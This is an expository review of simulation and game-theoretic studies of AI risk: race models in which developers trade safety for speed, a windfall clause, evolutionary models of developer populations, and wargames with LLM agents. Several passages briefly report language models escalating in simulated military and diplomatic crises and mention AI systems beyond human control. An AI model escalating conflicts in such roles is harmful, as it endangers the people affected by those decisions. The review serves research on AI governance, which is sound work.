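# Simulation studies of AI risk and governance: what they modelled and what they found

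## What counts as a simulation study of AI risk

A simulation study of AI risk runs a model of AI development forward, by computer or with human players, and reports what happens. The model usually contains companies or states that want advanced AI, rules for how they compete, and some chance that their work ends in disaster. Researchers use such models to examine accidents, crises between governments, and the fines, pledges and treaties that might prevent them. Many studies model an AI race, in which developers or states gain by reaching advanced AI first and can go faster by spending less on safety.

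Scientists began using computer simulation in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). In the narrow sense, a computer simulation is a program that works through a mathematical model step by step. A weather program, for instance, starts from the current state of the atmosphere, calculates its state a short time later, and repeats the calculation from that new state. A wider definition covers any process that imitates another, including an exercise in which people play rival governments.

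No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't study past cases to learn which policies preceded them, and causing one as an experiment would be unethical. Scientists commonly use simulation when data are sparse and experiments are impractical or unethical. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, say they used a wargame because comprehensive real-world data on high-stakes military and diplomatic decisions are rare.

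A model of an event no one has observed can be informative even though its results follow only from its assumptions, because people are poor at seeing what their assumptions jointly imply, especially when the people and firms under a rule adapt to it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, describes a regulator that requires bias audits and human oversight for high-risk hiring software. Firms respond by splitting one system into several components, each below the legal threshold, so the compliance record looks excellent while the discrimination persists. A model in which firms look for the cheapest lawful arrangement could reveal this before the rule took effect. Paz therefore values simulation for exposing unintended consequences, not for prediction.

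How good a model has to be depends on its purpose. Detailed numerical forecasts may require stricter standards than conclusions about how a class of systems generally behaves, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Wendy Parker. Most work on AI risk can reasonably aim only for general conclusions.

### The kinds of study

An invented example helps to tell the methods apart. Two companies race for a prize worth 100. Each can run a safety test, which slows it down, or skip the test. If both test or both skip, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips, it is certain to win. A winner that skipped the test faces a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys the prize.

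A few lines of algebra are enough to solve this game. If both companies test, each can expect 50. If both skip, each can expect 50(1 − *p*). If only one skips, it can expect 100(1 − *p*) and its rival gets nothing. Skipping is therefore better against a rival that tests whenever *p* is below one half. It is better against a rival that skips whenever *p* is below 1, because testing would earn nothing. So when *p* is below one half, each company skips whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had tested.

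This is a closed-form model, a mathematical model whose results can be worked out by algebra without running it. It takes payoffs, options and probabilities as inputs and produces a formula. Such a model can establish a mechanism, here that competition alone can push both companies into a choice that harms both. It can also establish an exact threshold, here one half, though the threshold holds only inside the model. Closed-form models are not simulations, but several simulations of AI races start from one and cannot be understood without it.

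The algebra becomes unmanageable when there are a hundred companies instead of two, some have many rivals and others few, and each can imitate companies that earn more. Evolutionary game theory studies populations like this, in which more profitable strategies spread by imitation. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) explains that researchers use computer simulation when exact results are hard to get, for example when the population forms a complex network. Many of these simulations are agent-based models, in which many separate decision-makers follow rules and the overall outcome emerges from their interaction. The inputs are the rules, the payoffs and who meets whom, and the output is the share of the population that ends up behaving in each way.

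Studies of this type support claims about mechanisms and, more usefully for a regulator, about thresholds. Han maps an AI race by the speed gained through unsafe development and the probability of disaster. In one region of the map, safe development is best for the group and spreads without intervention. In another, risky innovation is best for the group and also spreads without intervention. In the region between them, the group would do better with safe development but unsafe development wins out, and this is the only region where the model gives a reason to regulate. The existence of this middle region is a more secure finding than its borders, because placing a real technology on the map requires an estimate of its risk, and Han concedes that the data for such an estimate are usually limited, especially early in a technology's development.

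Growth models start with levels of quantities such as computing power, research effort and AI capability, and use equations for how each affects the others to calculate how they change over time. They don't represent individual decision-makers. Suppose AI systems do part of the research, so that each year's gain in capability is proportional to the current level raised to some power. If the power is one, capability grows by the same percentage every year. If it is higher, the percentage rises over time, and if it is lower, the percentage falls. A growth model can therefore support a claim about the threshold above which the percentage growth rate rises, but a claim about dates also needs a credible measurement of the power.

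Monte Carlo simulation means running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges, to get a distribution of results. The textbook example is estimating π. If a thousand grains are scattered at random over a square with a circle fitted inside it, the share that land in the circle will be close to π/4, so if 785 land there, the estimate of π is 3.14. Some philosophers don't call this simulation, arguing that the random draws don't imitate anything in the system under study. Studies of AI catastrophe use the method because it turns uncertain inputs into a probability, which is the kind of claim people most want.

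A Monte Carlo estimate is only as reliable as the evidence for its input ranges, and for AI catastrophe those ranges often come from judgement. In the example of the two companies, suppose nobody knows *p*, only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. Half of the draws fall below 0.5, so the simulation gives a 50 percent chance that skipping the test is the better choice whatever the rival does. Shortening the range to 0.1 to 0.6 raises that chance to 80 percent, even though nothing about the companies has changed.

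A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. Its inputs are the scenario, a set of roles and the players' own knowledge, and its output is a record of decisions and arguments. Players can do things for which the two-company model has no rule, such as stealing the rival's research, calling in a government, or signing an agreement and cheating on it. The method is therefore good at identifying possibilities that players or designers had overlooked. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such game and reports recurring storylines and changes in the facilitators' own views. The share of sessions that ended badly would not give the probability of a bad ending in the real world, because the designers wrote the rules and the players are not a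 random sample of heads of government.

The newest kind of study uses LLM agents as players. A large language model (LLM) is the type of AI system behind chatbots, and an LLM agent is one prompted to make decisions inside a simulation. Researchers supply the prompt, a description of the situation and usually a list of permitted actions, and they get back a log of the model's moves and its written reasons for them. They can repeat the game far more cheaply than with people. The kind of claim the log supports depends on what the model is meant to represent.

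### Calibration, validation and sensitivity analysis

Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model is small enough to show how modellers check their work. It places squares of two colours on a chessboard and gives each a preference for how many of its neighbours share its colour. Schelling found that after several rounds the board separated into blocks of one colour, whether the preferences were mild or strong.

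Suppose a researcher wants to apply the model to a real city. Calibration means setting the model's parameters from real data, so the researcher might survey households about the neighbours they want and use their answers instead of Schelling's assumed preference. Validation means checking the output against evidence not used to build the model, such as a census map of where people live. If the researcher had adjusted the preference until the simulated city resembled the map, the map could no longer serve as a test. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion still holds. Schelling's comparison of mild and strong preferences is a simple example, and it is what makes his result interesting.

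A model can pass all of these checks and still mislead. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, object that Schelling's model seems to make segregation the natural result of mutual dislike and leaves out structural racism and red-lining, the refusal of loans to people in certain districts. Several mechanisms can generate the same map, so a match shows that preferences could be enough to produce segregation, not that they did. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because the survey figure may have been wrong or the model may have needed to include banks. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) notes that calibration assumes an adequate model structure, but researchers can judge the structure only under particular parameter settings.

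Modellers also have to check that the program correctly implements the model they intended, which engineers call verification. Larooij and Törnberg write that researchers could almost never replicate earlier agent-based models, and that some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs.

Models of AI catastrophe can be only partly validated, because there are no data on such an event to compare them with. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) recommends comparing a model's results with independent data and with existing models, and consulting experts in the field. Here, the experts and existing models are weak checks, because the experts have not seen an AI catastrophe either and the existing models may share the same assumptions. A better option is to test one component of the model. For example, an experimenter can pay people to play a simplified AI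 race and see whether they behave as the simulated developers do. Sensitivity analysis needs no outside data, so modellers have little excuse for omitting it.

### Language models as stand-ins and as subjects

Researchers put LLM agents into simulations for two different purposes, and the same log of moves means different things under each.

Sometimes the language model stands in for people. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) contains a prompt describing an "AI ecosystem" with a regulator, a developer, a user and a commentariat that investigates the developer's claims. The regulator may trust developers or demand verification before deployment, and the developer may hurry or take care. The purpose is to learn what human regulators and companies would do, so the results are informative only to the extent that the model behaves as they would.

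The evidence on that point is discouraging. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting LLM agents to represent human behaviour, and found that many relied only on subjective judgements of whether the behaviour was believable. They also describe an experiment on a simulated version of Reddit, in which an early like or dislike swayed later votes more strongly than it does among people. Another problem is that a language model trained on accounts of a war may reproduce the alliances from memory, in which case a match with the historical record would be weak evidence that the simulated countries formed those alliances by reasoning.

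An LLM agent may make a sensible-looking move without understanding the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents play an AI race between companies and separately tested whether they understood it. Agents could recall the rules well but track the current position and calculate expected payoffs poorly. Changing the required answer format could also change their later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. Pham and colleagues compare the agents with published data on human players and expressly decline to treat them as replacements for people.

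Other studies measure the risk posed by the language model itself. Rivera and colleagues asked what might happen if governments gave language models a part in military and diplomatic decisions, so a difference from human behaviour would be a finding rather than a defect. In such a study, how closely the simulated task resembles one a government might actually assign matters more than how closely the model resembles people. Rivera and colleagues admit that their prompts probably affected the results, and they caution against treating the results as strong evidence about such agents in general. Findings of this type also go out of date quickly. The five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, have long since been superseded, whereas a sound result about how people behave in a crisis would still hold.

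Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) has both purposes. Three language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Payne treats their reasoning as a matter of AI safety in its own right, and also recommends such games as a tool for strategic analysis, provided researchers first calibrate the simulation against known patterns of human reasoning. The safety question doesn't require that calibration, so whether the evidence in any study of this kind is good enough depends on which purpose a given conclusion serves.

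### Which studies belong

This report covers published studies that model AI risk, racing or governance by running a system forward in time, plus the closed-form models on which those simulations build. The subject must be AI itself, so a climate or epidemic model that uses AI agents is excluded.

Tests of a single AI system's behaviour also do not count as simulation studies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presents language models with situations from game theory, including one in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development while a rival state faces the same decision. This closely resembles an arms race, but the benchmark scores a single model's choice, and no rival responds to that choice and changes the situation. Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, built a wargame in which eight simulated nations act on one another over fourteen turns.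 Escalation can grow out of these interactions, so the wargame counts as a simulation study even though its purpose is to assess language models.

Purely written scenarios do not count either, however careful they are. Paz's story of the hiring software is one, although Paz tells it while arguing for more simulation. Planners have used written scenarios since the 1960s and find them useful for preparing for futures that are plausible but not likely. In a written scenario, however, the writer decides what every party does, so the regulator's plan fails because Paz wrote the story that way. In a simulation, the modeller sets the rules or the roles and then must accept what the program or the players do with them.

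## A model of rival teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The model is closed-form, not a simulation, but later work on AI races, including the evolutionary simulations by Han and co-authors, studies the same trade-off between safety and speed.

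Each team has a capability, a number measuring how good it is at building AI. The model draws this number at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. For instance, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.4. Because only the winner's safety level counts, the chance of disaster is then 90 percent.

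A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All teams have the same enmity. The payoffs do not include harm to people outside the teams.

The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Abandoning all precautions can add at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that is usually too little to make up for lower capability, but if µ is 0.1, the race depends almost entirely on who takes more risk.

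Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it step by step, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

The simplest case has two teams and no secrets. Let *D* be the stronger team's lead in capability and *s* its safety level. To overtake it, the weaker team must set its own safety below *s* − *D*, so it can expect slightly less than *s* − *D* from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. These two values are equal when *s* = *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, the highest safety level at which the weaker team gains nothing by overtaking it, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*.

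With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the disaster risk is 60 percent. The weaker team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff from the leader's victory is already 0.2. With an enmity of 1, the leader's victory is worth nothing to the weaker team, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 80 percent. Both risk figures match the paper's formula.

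These are risks for a known lead. Armstrong and colleagues integrate over all possible leads to get the average risk before anyone knows the teams' capabilities. Averaging many random draws would give nearly the same answer. With µ at 1 and enmity *e* at 0.5, a first draw might give capabilities of 0.83 and 0.41. The lead is then 0.42, the leader's safety is 0.84 and the risk is 16 percent. A second draw of 0.30 and 0.25 gives a risk of 90 percent, and a third of 0.95 and 0.20 gives no risk. The average of these three is about 35 percent. An average over ten thousand draws would usually fall within one percentage point of the exact answer, which is 41.7 percent. At an enmity of 1, the exact answer is 66.7 percent.

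The draws replace only the averaging, so a program would still need the rule that the leader's safety is *D*/*e*, which comes from solving the game.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. Under public information, every team knows every team's capability, as in the case just worked through. Under private information, each team knows only its own. Under no information, teams do not know even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought the last condition was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

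With no information, every team chooses the same safety level, *s*, and has the same chance of winning, 1/*n* for *n* teams. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. The same cut adds danger in the races the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance when *s* is µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

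With private information, more capable teams take more care because they know they will probably win anyway. The danger comes from weak teams, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. With public information, the danger comes instead from close races, however strong the teams are.

The table shows what the paper's formulas give for some sample values.

| Teams | Maximum capability µ | Enmity *e* | No information | Private information | Public information |
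|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

Ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from people learning something true. In their abstract, they go further and claim that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their results do not fully support that claim, as they acknowledge in their discussion, because public information is safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low (first row). Public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at higher values of µ, because a close race between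 two strong teams remains fairly likely while a race in which every team is weak becomes rare.

The effect of adding teams also depends on what they know. Adding teams raises the risk under no information and under public information. Under private information, it raises the risk when µ is low and lowers it when µ is high, because the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five cuts the private-information risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent and more than doubles the public-information risk.

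Enmity and the weight of capability (µ) have simpler effects. In all three conditions, higher enmity never lowers the risk and higher µ never raises it. Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends mostly on the technology, although funders could favour research in which cutting corners brings little advantage. They see more scope for reducing enmity, through trust between groups, shared discoveries and joint projects. Merging teams would usually help too.

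The model subtracts safety from capability as if they had the same units, and nobody knows how to measure µ for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. With two teams, public information and an enmity of 1, raising µ from 1 to 5 cuts the risk from 66.7 to 18.7 percent. Even the directions of the effects depend on the assumptions, and the information result has proved especially sensitive to them.

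### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score is certain to win. Research rarely works like that, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the winner a matter of probability. The racers are two states developing a dangerous military technology. A parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a lead in score affects the chance of winning. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins 55 percent of the time at *m* = 1 and 77 percent at *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches 100 percent and the model reduces to the 2013 one.

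States are more careful when the outcome depends partly on luck, because they gain less from cutting corners. Under no information and under private information, risk rises with decisiveness wherever risk is above zero. For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that risk is higher when decisiveness is at its maximum than when it is at its minimum.

They confirm that having no information is never riskier than having private information. But whether public information is riskier than private information depends on how much luck affects the race. Teams that learn a rival's capability may find a wide gap, in which case both compete less, or a narrow one, in which case both cut safety to win. The added risk from narrow gaps can dominate when the race is highly decisive. With more luck, a small lead is worth less, so teams in a close race are more careful and the benefit of revealing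 wide gaps dominates instead. In the example they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

The plotted example is weak evidence that openness greatly increases risk. With the same µ and enmity, the 2013 formulas, which describe the race without luck, give a risk of 49.5 percent in both conditions. Openness would remain clearly riskier without luck only if µ were larger.

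Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate their argument with four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap between rivals. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, perhaps hoping the United States would give up the race. American officials did not know the true numbers, believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race is their example of a close contest with public information, because the United States gave its satellite programme priority again after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The cases make the mechanism easier to picture, but four hand-picked examples cannot validate the model.

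A further change makes the loser's precautions count. They are irrelevant in the 2013 model, but a real loser may also run dangerous tests. When both states' precautions count, each has less reason to be careful, because its own caution slows it down as much as before but determines only part of the safety. With no information, maximum enmity and both states' precautions counting equally, the formula gives half as much safety as before, unless the cap at full safety applies.

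### Changing the prize, the players and the timing

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the 2013 race model. Under such a clause, AI companies commit to donating a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. If the winner has to give much of the prize away, losing matters less, so the clause works exactly like a reduction in enmity. In the earlier example, the lead was 0.2 and enmity was 0.5. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value 80 percent as much as keeping the money, effective enmity falls to about 0.28, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and the disaster risk drops from 60 to 28 percent. The leader's expected payoff also rises from 0.40 to about 0.65, even after the donation.

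Bova and colleagues find that firms have most reason to join when the race is most dangerous. The result assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs and that the winner then pays. The second assumption is hard to accept for a technology this powerful, and Bova and colleagues mention that a winner might become strong enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, simplifies the contest to two players, the United States and China, which can each accelerate or cooperate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to match people at most intellectual work. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if both acted selfishly. According to RAND,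 cooperation becomes possible if both governments decide that the dangers of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, starts from the same dilemma but finds that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. The invented two-company game in the previous section is one only when the probability of disaster is below one half. Between one half and 1, it is stable for both companies to test or for both to skip testing, and trust could be enough to reach the better outcome.

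In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how market structure affects firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In markets below a critical size, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, but in larger markets firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Racing can still be rational for each firm if a rival would otherwise build the system and expose everyone to the same danger. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The 2013 model can't be used to study this effect because its teams have no budget to divide. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can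 each help in some circumstances.

In the models described so far, developers who choose a safety level do so only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to the maximum, and can react to each other. A safety threshold, representing alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' maximum speed. While the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

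The equilibrium depends on how severe that risk is. Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's, safety advances at half the maximum speed, and the disaster rate above the threshold is constant. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, two firms at the threshold will not keep pace with it permanently, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. Above 1, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Self-interested firms can therefore hold back without a regulator if they fear the disaster enough. However, a leader already far above the threshold may keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

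Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. They suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm could then break an understanding to hold back and build a lead before its rival noticed. If the delay were six months and safety advanced at half the maximum speed, the lead would equal three months of full-speed development. In the middle range of risk, restraint can survive only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could help by revealing progress before deployment.

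This does not refute the 2013 result, because information has a different use in each model. In the 2013 race, a team learns its position, makes one choice and cannot respond if a rival cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, the ability to respond deters cheating. But their model also makes a large simplification by assuming that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a worried firm can slow down but cannot spend more on safety research.

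## Simulated populations of developers, and a test on human players

The race models described so far assume that developers work out their best choice from what they know. In evolutionary game theory, developers instead imitate whoever earns more. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) applied this method to AI races because they lacked easy access to data on real ones. Later studies added penalties, pledges and networks to their model, and in a 2026 experiment people played a version of the race for money.

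### The rules of the race

Developers race in pairs, and each must complete *W* development steps to finish. A developer that takes all safety precautions completes one step per round, while one that ignores them completes *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. If *s* is 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes a 100-step race in about 67 rounds.

In each round, the two developers share a benefit *b* from the market for AI products in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first also wins a prize *B*, which the two split if they tie. Safe developers pay a cost *c* in every round for their precautions.

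Unsafe developers run two risks. In each round, they have a detection probability *q* of being caught and earning nothing from that round's market. A developer that is unsafe in every round also has a disaster probability *p* of suffering a setback and losing everything it earned in the race. For a developer that is unsafe in only half of its rounds, this probability is *p*/2.

In their main examples, Han and colleagues set *b* to 4, *c* to 1 and *s* to 1.5. If unsafe behaviour goes undetected, two safe developers each earn 1 per round from the market, after paying for precautions, and two unsafe developers each earn 2. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival 0.6. Leaving aside the prize and the disaster, a developer therefore earns more by ignoring safety, whatever its rival does.

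Developers can follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. This is the tit-for-tat strategy familiar from research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

### How a strategy spreads

The population usually has 100 developers, and each one's payoff is its average earnings per round in races against the others. From time to time a developer compares itself with another one picked at random. If its own payoff is *f* and the other's is *g*, it copies the other's strategy with probability

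1 / (1 + e^(−β(*g* − *f*))).

The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0, the probability of copying is always one half, so strategies spread by luck alone. At β = 0.1, the value in most of the examples, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 more and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 less. At very high values of β, developers almost always copy a higher earner and almost never copy a lower one. Developers in the model see only who did well, and they neither predict what rivals will do nor know the disaster probability.

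Occasionally a developer tries a new strategy at random. Han and colleagues assume this is so rare that the new strategy either dies out or spreads to every developer before anyone tries another. The population therefore spends almost all of its time in one of three states, in each of which every developer follows the same strategy. The stationary distribution is the long-run share of time spent in each state. Suppose there were only two strategies, safe and unsafe, and the unsafe strategy took over a safe population in 6 percent of attempts, while the safe strategy took over an unsafe population in 2 percent. The population would then be unsafe three quarters of the time.

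Han and colleagues compute these shares from the chance of each takeover, which has an exact formula because experiments with new strategies are so rare. A program could also estimate the shares by running the imitation process for a very long time and counting.

### Three zones in a short race

The results depend on whether the race is short or long. In a short race, the prize divided by the number of steps is much larger than market earnings per round. The main example has a prize of 10,000 and 100 steps. Two safe developers tie after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. If no disaster occurs, two unsafe developers also get 5,000 each, but in two thirds of the time, which makes 75 per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize, worth 150 per round. The table multiplies the unsafe payoffs by the chance of avoiding disaster and leaves out the small market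 earnings.

| Disaster probability | Each of two safe developers | Each of two unsafe developers | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Safe developer against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

Comparing the first two payoff columns shows which conduct is better for developers as a group. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. This threshold is 0.33 when the speed advantage *s* is 1.5.

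Which conduct spreads is a separate matter, because an unsafe developer also gains at the expense of safe ones. In a large population, the strategy that earns more when half the developers are safe and half are unsafe, called the risk-dominant strategy, can take over more easily. With this even split, a safe developer meets a safe rival half the time and earns 25 on average, while an unsafe developer averages 112.5(1 − *p*). Safety therefore has the advantage when *p* is above 0.78, or in general above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer gets a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, a total of three half prizes, while a safe developer gets only one half prize, against another safe developer.

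These two thresholds divide Han's map into three regions, which Han and colleagues call the compliance zone (above 0.78), the dilemma zone (between 0.33 and 0.78) and the innovation zone (below 0.33).

A disaster probability of 0.6 falls in the dilemma zone. With market earnings included and a detection probability of 0.5, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn 30.6 each. But when a single developer turns unsafe among 99 safe ones, it earns about 60 while they earn about 50. A safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one has a 73 percent chance of copying it. As more developers switch, the remaining safe ones lose more races, which makes switching more attractive. If these are the only two strategies, the formulas give about a 64 percent chance that the whole population eventually copies the single unsafe developer. A single safe developer in an unsafe population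 has practically no chance of being copied by everyone, since it would earn 1.8 while its rivals earn 30.6. The population ends up unsafe and earns about 40 percent less than when everyone was safe.

Conditional safety does not help in a short race. The conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind in the first round, never catches up and loses the prize, so Han and colleagues find the same threshold for "conditionally safe" as for "always safe".

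In the innovation zone, regulation would do harm by the model's measure. At a disaster probability of 0.2, forcing all developers to be safe would reduce each one's payoff from 60 to 50.

The dilemma zone contains two games. Up to a disaster probability of 0.67, or 1 − 1/(2*s*), an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78, an unsafe developer earns less than a safe one if its rival is safe. At 0.7, for example, turning unsafe against a safe rival reduces a developer's payoff from 50 to 45. Unsafe conduct still prevails in the long run, but developers in an industry that is already safe have no reason to become unsafe, so regulators might only need to reassure them about what their rivals are doing.

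In the compliance zone, at a disaster probability of 0.9, a lone safe developer in an unsafe population still earns less than the others because it never wins a prize. Safety starts to pay only once about 15 of the 100 developers have adopted it by chance. With the same settings as before, a single safe developer leads to this roughly once in a thousand attempts. The stationary distribution shows a population that is nearly always safe because unsafe developers take over a safe population far more rarely still. It does not show how long an industry that started out unsafe would take to change, and a real industry might not survive that many disasters.

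Adding competitors makes it harder for safety to spread. With *N* developers in each race, the threshold for the group's interest is unchanged, but the threshold above which safety spreads becomes 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. At a speed advantage of 1.5, this threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.94 with five. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

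Detection makes almost no difference in a short race, but only because of how Han and colleagues define it. A developer caught in every round loses its market earnings but still collects the prize. In a harsher version, a caught developer loses its market earnings for many later rounds, and the short-race result is the same because it can still collect the prize. The result does not apply to a regulator who could bar an unsafe developer from the prize.

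### The long race

In a long race, market earnings decide the outcome because the prize is so distant. Han and colleagues use a race of a million steps, so two safe developers who split the prize each get 0.005 per round from it. The group's interest then depends on detection rather than speed.

Without detection, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the probability of disaster. The group therefore does better with safety when *p* is above 0.5. According to the paper, conditionally safe developers have the advantage over unsafe ones when *p* is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the dilemma is reversed, because the population settles on safe conduct although the developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues infer that policy should promote risk-taking in that range.

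Part of this reverse dilemma seems to come from an inconsistency in the preprint. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one also acts unsafely from the second round on. By the rule stated in the text, it should then face almost the full disaster probability, but in the payoff table it faces none. If it faced the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the reverse dilemma would disappear when there is no detection.

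With a detection probability of 0.5, the reverse dilemma remains after the correction. When the public finds out about an unsafe developer, its safe rival gets the whole market for that round, so a safe developer earns 1.8 per round against an unsafe one, compared with 1 against another safe one. Safety then has the advantage at any disaster probability, although the group would earn more from risk-taking whenever that probability is below 0.33. Monitoring can plausibly deter risks that are worth taking, though "worth taking" here means profitable for developers. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff of the developers in the population, and their model does not include losses to users or bystanders.

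### Who suffers the disaster

The base model assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. In the 2013 race model, a disaster harms every team, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model it ends both firms' profits. The base model's assumption is wrong for the outcomes that worry people most, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control.

Han and colleagues anticipate this objection. In their supplement, a disaster also destroys a fraction of the safe rival's payoff, from none to all of it. The short-race thresholds do not change. *To Regulate or Not*, the 2020 journal version, claims in its abstract that the results hold for collective as well as individual setbacks.

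The algebra is right, but the test is weak. In a short race, a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so a disaster can take away only its market earnings. These are 1.8 in the example, which is negligible next to payoffs of 50 or 150. Han and colleagues also leave the payoff for two unsafe developers unchanged, so neither suffers from the other's disaster, even though shared harm would matter most in that case.

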